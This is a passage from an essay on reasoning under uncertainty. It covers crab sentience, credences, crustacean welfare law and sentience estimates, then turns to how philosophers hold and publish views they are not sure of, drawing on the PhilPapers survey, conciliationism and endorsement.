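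The researchers present the drop in tail flips after lidocaine as evidence of nociception, but it is much weaker evidence of pain. Lidocaine blocks signals in sensory nerves, so it should reduce tail flips whether or not the lobster feels anything. For someone who already accepts that lobsters have nociception, the likelihood ratio for pain is close to 1.

The shore crabs' behaviour is harder to explain as a reflex, but people can disagree about how strongly it suggests that crabs feel pain. Suppose two biologists each start with a credence of 0.4 that crabs feel pain, and both think the probability that a crab that feels pain would balance shock against light is 0.95. One thinks the probability for a crab with no feelings is 0.9, and her credence rises only to about 0.41. The other thinks it is 0.3, and his credence rises to about 0.68. In the Flemish study of sick children, researchers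 could count how often doctors had a gut feeling about a child who turned out to be well. The biologists can't settle their disagreement with a similar count, because nobody has a group of crabs known to feel nothing.

*A History of Pain Studies and Changing Attitudes to the Welfare of Crustaceans* reviews decades of experiments on whether crustaceans feel pain. It concludes that the experiments have made this more likely but haven't proved it, and that we may never know for certain.

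### Legislating without certainty

The UK government acted without certainty that crabs feel pain. LSE's *Octopuses, crabs and lobsters to be recognised as sentient beings* (2021) reports that, after the review, the government extended an animal sentience bill to cover decapods and cephalopods. Section 5 of the UK Parliament's *Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022* defines "animal" to include any decapod crustacean.

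The Act set up a committee to report on whether ministers give proper regard to animal welfare when they make policy, but it didn't require cooks to do anything differently. In 2026, the Animal Sentience Committee's *Welfare implications of legislative differences in the definition of ‘animals’* pointed out that both the main animal welfare law and the law on animal experiments still excluded decapods. A British researcher can therefore do something painful to a crab without the licence she would need for an octopus.

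Separate rules on slaughter already forbid causing invertebrates avoidable pain. According to UK Human Rights Blog's *Decapod Crustaceans under the Law* (2026), campaigners argued in July 2026 that these rules make live boiling illegal. Boiling can take several minutes, but a competent person can kill a lobster by splitting it within ten seconds, so any pain from boiling is avoidable. SAGB's *Crustacean welfare statement* (2026), from the shellfish industry's trade association, quotes the government's December 2025 promise to publish guidance for England saying that live boiling is unacceptable. The Staff Canteen's *UK government maintains plan to end boiling of live crustaceans* notes that the government gave no date for doing so. Switzerland, Norway, Austria and New Zealand already have national rules on crustacean welfare. IBTimes UK's *NYC Lawmakers Move To Ban Restaurants From Throwing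 Live Lobsters and Crabs* (November 2026) reported on a New York City bill that would stop restaurants boiling these animals alive and fine repeat offenders.

A legislator can vote for a law protecting crabs without believing that they feel pain. She may use "crabs can suffer" as a premise for making law because she thinks wrongly denying their suffering would be worse than wrongly assuming it. Philosophers call this use of a premise acceptance. British officials reasoned this way in 1993 when they extended the law on animal experiments to the common octopus. Their advisers had said that the evidence was too weak for certainty, but that the octopus should have the benefit of the doubt.

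### A single number

The cook could state his view as a credence. Some researchers have published such numbers. Waldhorn, Davis and colleagues explain in *Estimating Invertebrate Sentience* that their four-person team at Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, split evenly over whether to give numbers. Daniela Waldhorn thought the science too immature for informative numbers, so she sorted the animals into verbal categories and put crabs under "probably yes". Marcus Davis gave numbers but doubted that they were well calibrated.

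Duffy, in *Welfare Range and Probability of Sentience Distributions*, later produced estimates for the same organisation. The average probability of sentience was 0.93 for pigs, 0.78 for octopuses, 0.43 for crabs, 0.30 for ants and 0.08 for earthworms. The method had four steps:

1. Duffy took starting probabilities from three members of the earlier team, including Waldhorn, whose verbal categories she converted into numbers. The average for crabs was 0.434.
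2. For each trait that might indicate sentience, she turned reviewers' verdicts into probabilities. "Likely yes", for example, became 75 to 100 per cent. A computer then generated 10,000 possible crabs, each with some of the traits and without others.
3. She compared each crab's score with a score for traits that humans can display unconsciously. A higher score than the human one raised the probability of sentience, and a lower score reduced it.
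4. To make the adjustment cautious, she raised the ratio of the two scores to the power of ¼. A ratio of 16, for instance, would count as only 2. Duffy calls this choice somewhat arbitrary and says that ½ would have been equally justified, in which case the same ratio would count as 4.

The final average for crabs was 0.426, so the last three steps hardly changed the estimate. It mostly reflects what three people thought in 2019. They had already reviewed much of the evidence, which makes their opinions more informative, but the later steps may count some of that evidence again.

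A single number makes it easy to compare animals and decide when a precaution is worth taking, but it doesn't show how the estimate was made. The median for crabs was only 0.31 because the three sets of starting opinions were far apart. Duffy also treated traits as absent when reviewers marked them "unknown", which lowers the estimates for animals that scientists have barely studied. The estimate for salmon was 0.45, slightly above the one for crabs, but Duffy had no starting probability for salmon and used the one for crabs. Someone who saw only the two results might think the animals were assessed independently.

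### A range of numbers

The cook may feel that any single number would be too exact. An imprecise credence represents his confidence as a range instead. The main argument for such credences is that a single number can't show how much evidence it is based on.

John Maynard Keynes made a similar point in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921). Suppose you draw one ball from an urn that you know contains equal numbers of black and white balls, and another from an urn whose proportions you don't know. Keynes thought the probability of white was one half in both cases, but that the argument for this figure had more *weight* with the first urn, because you had more relevant evidence. In his view, new relevant evidence always adds weight, even when it lowers the probability.

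Keynes kept weight separate from probability. The philosopher James Joyce goes further and argues that a precise credence is the wrong response to sparse or ambiguous evidence. If the cook treats every possibility as equally likely, his credence depends on how he lists the possibilities, and he knows nothing about crabs that favors one list over another. If the possibilities are that crabs feel pain and that they don't, his credence that they feel pain is 0.5. If they are that crabs feel pain, that they have only other feelings and that they feel nothing, it is about 0.33.

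Joyce compares someone with an imprecise credence to a committee whose members each have a precise one. If every member thinks a crab is more likely than a jellyfish to feel pain, she thinks so too. She has no settled view on questions where the members disagree.

Duffy gives a range as well as an average, with 90 per cent of the results for crabs falling between 0.08 and 0.85. The range comes with probabilities for the different numbers, which makes it slightly different from an imprecise credence, and someone making a decision would normally act on the average. But suppose the cook's confidence is imprecise and covers everything from 0.08 to 0.85. If sparing a crab the pain of boiling does 19 times as much good as a needless precaution does harm, the precaution is worth taking when the probability that crabs feel pain is above 5 per cent. Every number in his range is higher than that, so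 he can act without choosing between them. If the threshold were 50 per cent, he couldn't decide from the range alone.

The ends of the range also need justification. If the cook can't defend 0.43 against 0.40, he may find it just as hard to defend 0.08 against 0.05. A very wide range responds slowly to evidence. Suppose an experiment has a likelihood ratio of 3 in favour of pain. Updating each end separately moves his range to about 0.21 to 0.94, which is almost as wide as before. If he had started with every number from 0 to 1, no such experiment could have narrowed his range.

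### Elga's two bets

Adam Elga's *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp* (2010) argues that a rational person never has an imprecise credence. Suppose that someone offers you two bets on the same proposition, one straight after the other, and you know that both are coming:

| | If the proposition is true | If it is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet A | Lose $10 | Win $15 |
| Bet B | Win $15 | Lose $10 |
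| Both | Gain $5 | Gain $5 |

If your credence in the proposition is c, bet A is worth $15 − $25c on average and bet B is worth $25c − $10. You should accept A if c is below 0.6 and B if c is above 0.4. Every number from 0 to 1 meets at least one of these conditions, so a person with a precise credence will never want to refuse both.

Now suppose your credence ranges from 0.08 to 0.85. Bet A has an expected value of $13 at the low end and −$6.25 at the high end. Bet B's is −$8 at the low end and $11.25 at the high end. If you accept only bets with a positive expected value across your whole range, you refuse both and give up the $5 you would be certain to gain by taking them together.

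Nobody could settle a bet on whether crabs feel pain, because there is no agreed test, but other choices can have the same structure as a bet. Suppose a port could buy cheaper storage tanks, which would do 15 units of good if crabs feel nothing and 10 units of harm if they feel pain. It could also buy a machine for stunning crabs, which would do 15 units of good if they feel pain and waste 10 units if they don't. Buying both does 5 units of good either way. But if the manager has a wide enough range of credences that crabs feel pain, and insists that each purchase look good across the whole range, she will buy neither.

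One reply is that she should use a more relaxed rule that lets her accept any option that looks good on at least one credence in her range. This rule lets her accept both bets, but it also lets her refuse both, which Elga thinks is irrational.

A defender of imprecise credence can instead ask her to judge the two bets as a plan. Accepting both beats refusing both by $5 at every number in her range, so refusing both is a bad plan. But once she has turned down A, her prospects with B are the same as those of someone who was never offered A and who may reasonably refuse B. It seems odd that she must accept B because of a bet she has already turned down. The defender can answer that people often have reason to stick to a plan they have begun, though Elga would want to know why a perfectly rational person should need a plan here.

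Sarah Moss compares imprecise credence to a moral dilemma. Someone torn between two duties may act on one and later change her mind. Similarly, a person might refuse bet A while she thinks the proposition likely, then refuse bet B after coming to think it unlikely. Each choice makes sense at the time, even though refusing both bets costs her $5.

Elga's example is a good reason not to consider each bet in isolation, but it is less convincing as an argument about what the evidence supports. A credence of either 0.01 or 0.99 that crabs feel pain would keep the manager from refusing both bets, but that gives her no reason to think either number is a sensible response to what scientists know about crabs.

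### A realistic possibility

The cook could also avoid numbers, as a group of scientists and philosophers did in the New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness, launched in April 2024. Its signatories hold that there is "at least a realistic possibility" of conscious experience in all vertebrates and many invertebrates, including decapods and insects. They consider it irresponsible to ignore this possibility in decisions that affect an animal.

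Birch uses the related term "sentience candidate". *Sentience in decapod crustaceans* (2022), an article version of the LSE review, calls decapods a "controversial sentience candidate". In *The Edge of Sentience* (2024), Birch defines a sentience candidate by two conditions. There must be a realistic possibility of sentience that it would be irresponsible to ignore, and enough evidence to identify risks to the animal's welfare and design precautions. The second condition matters in practice because, if we had no idea what harmed crabs, a cook who suspected that they felt pain still wouldn't know whether to boil, chill or split them.

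Terms like these let people with different credences agree on what to do. Two people whose credences that crabs feel pain are 0.1 and 0.8 can both sign the declaration and support a ban on live boiling. But the same label covers very different cases. Octopuses and ants both qualify as realistic possibilities, though Duffy puts octopuses at 0.78 and ants at 0.30. A charity that can afford to help only one of them needs a finer distinction, and Waldhorn's ordered categories at least provide a ranking.

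"Realistic" is also vague. The declaration's signatories may disagree about what it means as widely as Sherman Kent's colleagues did about "serious possibility". That matters less if the phrase is only meant to prompt a closer look at possible precautions, but readers still can't tell how likely the signatories think it is that a crab feels pain.

In this language, the cook can say, "I believe there's a realistic possibility that it hurts, but I don't believe that it hurts." As with Sankey and the car in the ravine, though, believing that something might be true is not enough for a hunch that it is. The cook leans towards thinking that the crab feels pain, but someone who leans the other way could say the same sentence.

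### Credences nobody can check

We can't check credences about crab pain against a record of outcomes, as we can with a weather forecaster's probabilities. A credence of 0.43 may therefore seem no better or worse than one of 0.8, or both may even seem meaningless.

The lack of an agreed test is most serious for de Finetti's view of credence as betting behaviour, since no bet on crab pain could ever pay out. It is less serious for Ramsey's view, which lets us ask the cook to imagine a judge who knows everything. The judge lets him choose between winning a prize if crabs feel pain and winning the same prize if he draws a red ball from an urn of 100 balls. If he has no preference when 43 of the balls are red, his credence is about 0.43. The comparison measures the cook's confidence even though the judge is imaginary.

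His actual choices also provide some evidence, but it is harder to interpret. If he pays $1 to stun a crab, he might be fairly sure that it feels pain and care a little, or doubt that it does and care a lot. To separate his credence from how much he cares, we could ask what he would pay to prevent the same amount of pain in an animal he was sure could feel it. If he would pay $2, his credence about the crab is roughly 0.5.

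So a credence can have meaning without a way to check it, but it is harder to say what makes one credence better than another. Coherence rules out some combinations. If the cook's credence that crabs feel pain is 0.43, his credence that at least one kind of crustacean does can't coherently be 0.3. But someone can be coherent while being almost certain that crabs feel pain, or almost certain that they don't.

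A good record of forecasting related questions helps a little more. Researchers could forecast whether injured crabs will learn to seek out an anaesthetic, or whether another laboratory will get the same results with shock and bright light. Davis thought that, for many invertebrates, a probability of sentience was largely a forecast of what future studies would find. Someone who often gets these questions right probably understands crabs well. But two people could predict every experiment equally well and still disagree about whether the behaviour involves any feeling, and their records wouldn't show who was right.

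Someone who raises his credence in crab pain after every favourable experiment should also be prepared to lower it after unfavourable ones. For example, crustaceans show no reaction to capsaicin, the chemical that makes chillies hot, and morphine doesn't seem to work as a painkiller in them. Perhaps he shouldn't lower his credence by much, since birds don't find capsaicin painful either, and few scientists doubt that birds feel pain.

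The cook can check his credence for consistency before anyone does the next experiment. Suppose it is 0.4, and a version of Crook's octopus experiment on crabs would raise it to 0.6 if it succeeded and lower it to 0.3 if it failed. These numbers are consistent only if he thinks the chance of success is one in three, because 1/3 × 0.6 + 2/3 × 0.3 = 0.4. If he expects the experiment to succeed four times out of five, the same calculation gives 0.54. He then has to raise his present credence or admit that the experiment would change it less than he said.

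## Philosophers' own views: defending a position without believing it

Philosophers have no agreed test for whether people have free will or whether God exists, just as the cook has none for whether crabs feel pain. Unlike the cook, who can keep his view to himself, philosophers publish their views and defend them for years against colleagues who know the same arguments and reject them.

### What philosophers accept and lean towards

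In *Philosophers on Philosophy* (2023), Bourget and Chalmers report the results of their 2020 survey of philosophers' views, which they ran through PhilPapers, an online database of philosophical research. They invited 7,685 philosophers, most of them in English-speaking countries, and 1,785 (23 per cent) completed the survey. Everyone received 40 main questions and at least 10 of a further 60. Respondents could "accept" or "lean toward" each answer, endorse several answers, write in their own, or call themselves agnostic.

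PhilPapers' *Survey Results* gives these figures for four of the main questions:

| Question | Accept or lean toward |
|---|---|
| Is there a God? | No 67%, yes 19% |
| Is the mind physical? | Yes (physicalism) 52%, no 32% |
| Do we have free will? | Yes, even if earlier causes determine everything we do (compatibilism) 59%; yes, but only if they don't (libertarianism) 19%; no 11% |
| What is the best general theory of ethics? | One based on character (virtue ethics) 37%, on duties (deontology) 32%, on outcomes (consequentialism) 31% |

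The respondents weren't a random sample. Specialists in metaphysics and epistemology, for instance, were about one and a half times as common among them as among those invited. But Bourget and Chalmers found that correcting for specialism and gender changed few results by more than three percentage points.

These percentages combine respondents who accept a view with those who only lean towards it. The 52 per cent for physicalism could therefore be mostly convinced physicalists or mostly people with a slight preference.

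It isn't obvious what someone reports by ticking "lean toward". For some comparisons, PhilPapers scores an answer at 100 for people who accept it, 75 for those who lean towards it and 50 for those who are neutral. On this scale, leaning looks like a weaker degree of accepting, but the scores are a convention and don't measure anyone's credences. A philosopher whose credence is 0.4 in consequentialism and 0.3 in each of its two rivals could naturally tick "lean toward consequentialism" even though she thinks it is probably false.

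Leaning sounds like suspicion by Aquinas's standard, but his "slight motive" poorly describes someone who has studied free will for 20 years and finds the arguments nearly balanced. It better describes her colleague in another field, who read two papers on free will as a student. Both tick the same box on the form. If a best guess is a belief, both also believe the answer they lean towards.

Few respondents lacked a view. Only about 5 per cent of those who answered the free will question called themselves agnostic or undecided. Philosophers also seemed not to change their minds much. Among people who took both this survey and an earlier one in 2009, support for most views changed by less than two percentage points, though changes in opposite directions could have cancelled out.

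### Why disagreement threatens belief

Many philosophers think the people in this survey should be less sure of themselves. Barnett, in *Philosophy Without Belief*, sets out a simple version of the argument:

1. If you have good reason to think that the people who disagree with you are as trustworthy on the question as you and your allies are, you should withhold belief.
2. Many disagreements in philosophy are like this.
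3. So philosophers shouldn't believe many of their controversial views.

The first premise is a form of *conciliationism*, the view that disagreement with people as capable as you should make you less confident. To support the second, Barnett quotes Hilary Kornblith, who has spent much of his career defending one theory of justified belief. Kornblith says it would be reassuring to think he was cleverer than his opponents or had better evidence, but he knows neither is true. David Christensen adds that the camps in philosophy overlap. Your allies on free will may be your opponents on ethics, so you can hardly suppose that the people who agree with you are an unusually intelligent or honest group.

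One objection is that people who are equally good at philosophy in general may not be equally reliable about a particular question. Barnett accepts this but points out that general ability is still some guide to reliability on particular questions.

An argument can also be less secure than it looks even if no one has objected to it. Suppose a philosopher derives physicalism from five independent premises and has a credence of 0.9 in each. Her credence that all five are true should be 0.9^5, or about 0.59. Physicalism could be true even if one of her premises is false, so her credence in it may be higher, but the argument alone supports a credence of at most 0.59. If disagreement then lowers her credence in each premise to 0.8, that figure falls to 0.33. The same problem arises on a larger scale in the example of the 300 claims.

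If philosophers responded to disagreement by giving up their beliefs, it is unclear what they would be doing when they defended a theory. Goldberg, in *Defending Philosophy in the Face of Systematic Disagreement*, worries that philosophy would then involve making claims without justification, and perhaps insincerely. Barnett compares defending a theory without believing it to competitive debating, where people argue well for whichever side they are assigned. But many philosophers want to defend what seems right to them, and Barnett thinks they often do more energetic and creative work when they can.

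### Speculation

Goldberg's solution is that philosophers can hold their views as speculations. To speculate that something is true, in this sense, is to regard it as more likely than not while thinking that the total evidence isn't good enough to justify believing it. The attitude is rational if the evidence, including the evidence from disagreement, does make the view more likely than not but doesn't justify believing it.

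This is close to Sankey's state of mind when he heard the thud. But a speculating philosopher, unlike someone with a hunch, may be able to fill a book with her reasons. Speculating also requires a view about how good one's evidence is, which someone with a hunch may never have considered.

Speculation works less well when there are more than two options. Suppose the three theories of ethics are equally popular and between them cover every plausible view. A conciliationist should then have a credence of about one third in each, so nobody can rationally speculate that any of them is true. Even a philosopher who gives deontology 0.4 and the others 0.3 each doesn't consider deontology more likely than not, as speculation requires. Barnett suggests relaxing the definition so that a speculation need only be the most likely option. The mechanic's view about the fuel pump would then qualify, though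 again only if the question is which part is faulty.

Goldberg thinks that having a philosophical view requires speculating, and he finds something "slightly perverse" in holding a view that you expect the evidence to count against. But he doesn't claim that speculating is all there is to having a view, since people who hold one usually defend it more persistently than a mere speculator would.

Barnett disagrees, using the example of a team of five people solving a logic problem. Each works alone for a minute, then they vote in turn, and the majority answer goes forward. Vi is right 90 per cent of the time and everyone else 75 per cent, independently of one another. Vi votes first, and her answer is the opposite of yours. The chance that you are right and she is wrong is 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.075, and the chance of the reverse is 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.225. Your credence in your own answer should therefore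 drop to 0.075/0.3, or 0.25. Yet you should still vote for it, because the team is right about 93 per cent of the time if everyone votes for the answer they worked out, compared with 90 per cent if everyone copies Vi.

The example shows that it can be useful to put forward an answer you think is probably wrong. It is less clear that you *hold* that answer, because your teammates will take your vote only as a report of your own working.

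### Setting the disagreement aside

Barnett proposes that your philosophical view should be whatever seems right to you when you leave out the evidence from other philosophers' agreement or disagreement. He calls this attitude a disagreement-insulated inclination.

Barnett's main example is Pat, a physicalist at a time when most experts are too. Expert opinion then swings towards dualism, the view that the mind is not wholly physical. Pat studies the new arguments and finds them weak. Suppose the arguments alone would give her a credence of 0.8 in physicalism, but counting her colleagues' opinions brings it down to 0.4. If she had to bet, she should bet on dualism. But it would be strange for her to become a dualist just because dualism is popular, when she still thinks physicalism has the better arguments. On Barnett's account, she remains a physicalist.

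We can all reason in this way to some extent. A juror who has seen a video that the judge then excludes can still ask what the rest of the evidence supports. But if the video clearly showed the defendant committing the crime, the juror could hardly sincerely call him innocent. Barnett therefore has to explain why Pat is different.

He answers that disagreement is evidence about how well you have reasoned, and that learning you may have reasoned badly doesn't make the reasoning look bad. Basil, for example, solves a logic problem and then learns that she had taken a drug that makes people get such problems wrong half the time. Her credence in her answer falls to 0.5, but she can still explain step by step why it seems right and could say little for the opposite answer. Similarly, in a visual illusion, two patches of the same grey still look different after you learn that they match.

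An inclination of this kind is rational if the remaining evidence really supports it. Suppose Sage took the same drug, lost track of a negation sign and reached the opposite answer to Basil's. Both now have a credence of 0.5, but only Basil's inclination is fully rational, because Basil made no mistake. Barnett accepts that some philosophers are like Sage. This is uncomfortable because Sage's reasoning looks as good to her as Basil's does to Basil.

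Unlike an inclination, a hunch normally responds to everything a person knows. If ten neighbours had told Sankey that they thought it was a car, his hunch about the branch would have weakened. Pat's inclination doesn't weaken when her colleagues disagree, because she has deliberately set their opinions aside. She could even say, "I'm a physicalist, but I suspect that dualism is true," because her suspicion, unlike her philosophical view, follows her overall credence.

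Which of the two she should act on depends on the action. Barnett imagines 50 doctors who treat and research an illness. Forty-five of them think drug X works better, while Holly and four others favour drug Y. In past disputes, the larger group has been right nine times out of ten. Holly should therefore prescribe X, but perhaps she should study Y, since the doctors could learn more if they don't all study the same drug.

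Barnett thinks philosophers should still correct for some evidence of their own unreliability, such as learning that they are too fond of elegant theories. They could all correct such biases and still hold a variety of views. Disagreement is different because they would all suspend judgment if they all gave it full weight. Even the first person to consider a new question would have to suspend judgment if she could predict that others would disagree with her. So which evidence Pat may set aside depends partly on what is good for philosophy as a whole.

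### Endorsement and acceptance

Will Fleisher focuses on the good of the whole field. In *Rational Endorsement*, he describes endorsement as the committed advocacy that researchers give their own theories. A researcher who endorses a theory argues for it, builds her work on it, and doesn't drop it at the first serious objection. This can be rational even if she thinks the theory is probably false, because the reasons for endorsing it aren't limited to evidence that it is true. It may also matter that the theory is promising and that hardly anyone else is working on it.

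Like Palmira's hypothesis, endorsement guides inquiry, but it also commits a person to defending the theory to others. A hunch involves no such commitment. Sankey could have had his without telling anyone, and he would have had no reason to stand by it once he saw a car in the ravine. He also could not have formed it on the grounds that too few people were investigating branches. In *A Defense of Endorsement*, Fleisher adds that endorsement can be more resilient than belief while allowing humility. A researcher can admit that a new objection makes her theory less likely and still spend the next five years trying to answer it.

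Both proposals draw on an older distinction between belief and acceptance. In *An Essay on Belief and Acceptance* (1992), L. Jonathan Cohen described belief as a disposition to feel that something is true, and acceptance as a policy of using it as a premise. A lawyer can decide to argue from the premise that her client is innocent, even if she can't decide to feel that he is. Acceptance is rational if using the premise serves your purpose. It doesn't require you to lean towards the proposition at all, so it is further from a hunch than speculation or inclination is.

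Bas van Fraassen used the word "accept" somewhat differently in *The Scientific Image* (1980). For him, accepting a scientific theory means believing that it is right about everything we can observe and committing yourself to working with it. A physicist can accept a theory of electrons and remain agnostic about whether electrons exist. This definition is hard to apply to philosophy, because rival philosophical theories often agree about what we will observe. Compatibilists and libertarians about free will, for example, expect people to behave in the same ways.

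Cohen's version applies more easily, but it doesn't distinguish a philosopher from a debater, who also argues from premises she may not believe. Endorsement has some of the same difficulty, since a researcher might endorse a theory mainly because it needs a defender. Fleisher replies that endorsement can be sincere because it isn't deceptive. That seems right when the audience knows how researchers use their claims, but a newspaper reader who sees "Philosopher says we have no free will" may not know this.

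### Publishing claims you don't believe

Philosophers have argued about this most directly in connection with publishing. Alexandra Plakias holds that authors needn't believe what they publish, partly on grounds of fairness. If belief were required, someone who suspends judgment on every controversial question because of disagreement could publish very little. In *Publishing, Belief, and Self-Trust* (2022), she says she has underconfident authors in mind, while her critics are thinking of cagey or dishonest ones. An underconfident author might be a graduate student who finds a good objection to a famous theory but can't quite believe that she is right and its defenders are wrong.

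In *The Belief Norm of Academic Publishing*, Buckwalter defends the opposite rule, that researchers should believe certain claims they publish. He grants that the rule has drawbacks but argues that research as a whole benefits from it. In *Against Publishing Without Belief*, Basu compares publishing without belief to fake news. Academics and journalists both work under pressure to publish, which can corrupt what they produce.

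Sarıhan's *Problems with Publishing Philosophical Claims We Don't Believe* describes and criticises Fleisher's middle position. Fleisher distinguishes claims meant to promote debate, such as "the mind is physical", from claims that add to the evidence everyone relies on, such as a report that most people in an experiment gave a certain answer. Fleisher would let authors publish the first kind without believing them, but not the second. This is sensible as far as it goes, since readers can assess an argument about the mind for themselves but have to trust the author about what happened in her experiment.

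Sarıhan objects that an author who doubts her own thesis usually has a reason for doubting it. If she thinks one of her premises is weak, for example, she is hiding something relevant to the debate from her readers. Publishing without belief is harmless only if her doubt has nothing to do with the particular claim, as when she is sceptical about all controversial philosophy.

By this standard, Pat may publish a defence of physicalism. She doubts it only because so many of her colleagues reject it, and her readers already know that. The philosopher with five premises is in a different position if she privately thinks one of them is much shakier than the others, because her readers don't know about that doubt. She can still publish the paper if she hedges, as the mechanic does, and writes "Here is an argument for physicalism, and its third premise is the one I'm least sure of".

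### Continuing to believe

Philosophers don't need these substitutes if they can rationally keep believing their theories. Seminar's *Persistent disagreement* names Thomas Kelly and Richard Foley among those who think it can be reasonable to keep an opinion when an equally capable person rejects it. Most respondents to the PhilPapers survey would probably have some sympathy with them, since 70 per cent accepted or leaned towards the view that two people with the same evidence can rationally disagree. Nineteen per cent took the opposite view.

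One defence of this position is that the two people never have quite the same evidence. *Rational Disagreement Defended* (2010) argues that even people who know they share all the relevant considerations may rationally think that their evidence differs. For example, Peter van Inwagen, who thinks free will is incompatible with determinism, disagreed about this with David Lewis, whom he greatly admired. His best guess was that he had some insight that Lewis lacked and that he couldn't put into words. A belief based on such an insight would have much in common with a hunch. But Lewis could have said the same about van Inwagen, and neither had a track record on free will that could show whose insight to trust.

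Walker argues in *Epistemic Permissiveness and the Problem of Philosophical Disagreement* that in many philosophical disputes it doesn't help to say that the evidence permits more than one response. To see one difficulty, suppose that a third of philosophers believe each of the three theories of ethics, that no two of the theories can both be true, and that everyone has reasoned impeccably. At least two thirds still believe something false. A deontologist who knows this may have done nothing wrong, but she still needs a reason to think that she is in the lucky third.

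Philosophers who want to keep their beliefs can also argue that conciliationism undermines itself. Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction* raises the worry that, because many good philosophers reject the view, a conciliationist who meets a committed opponent should apparently stop believing it. Fleisher replies in *How to Endorse Conciliationism* that a conciliationist can stop believing the view and endorse it instead. Christensen, one of its best-known defenders, said lightheartedly in an interview with 3:16 AM that he suspected he was a little more confident in conciliationism than it allowed him to be.

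However, the objection doesn't restore philosophers' original confidence. Suppose Pat thinks conciliationism is as likely to be true as false. If it is true, her credence in physicalism should be 0.4, and if it is false, she may keep her original 0.8. A natural compromise is to average the two figures, giving 0.6, which would leave her about as confident in physicalism as Sankey was that a branch had fallen.
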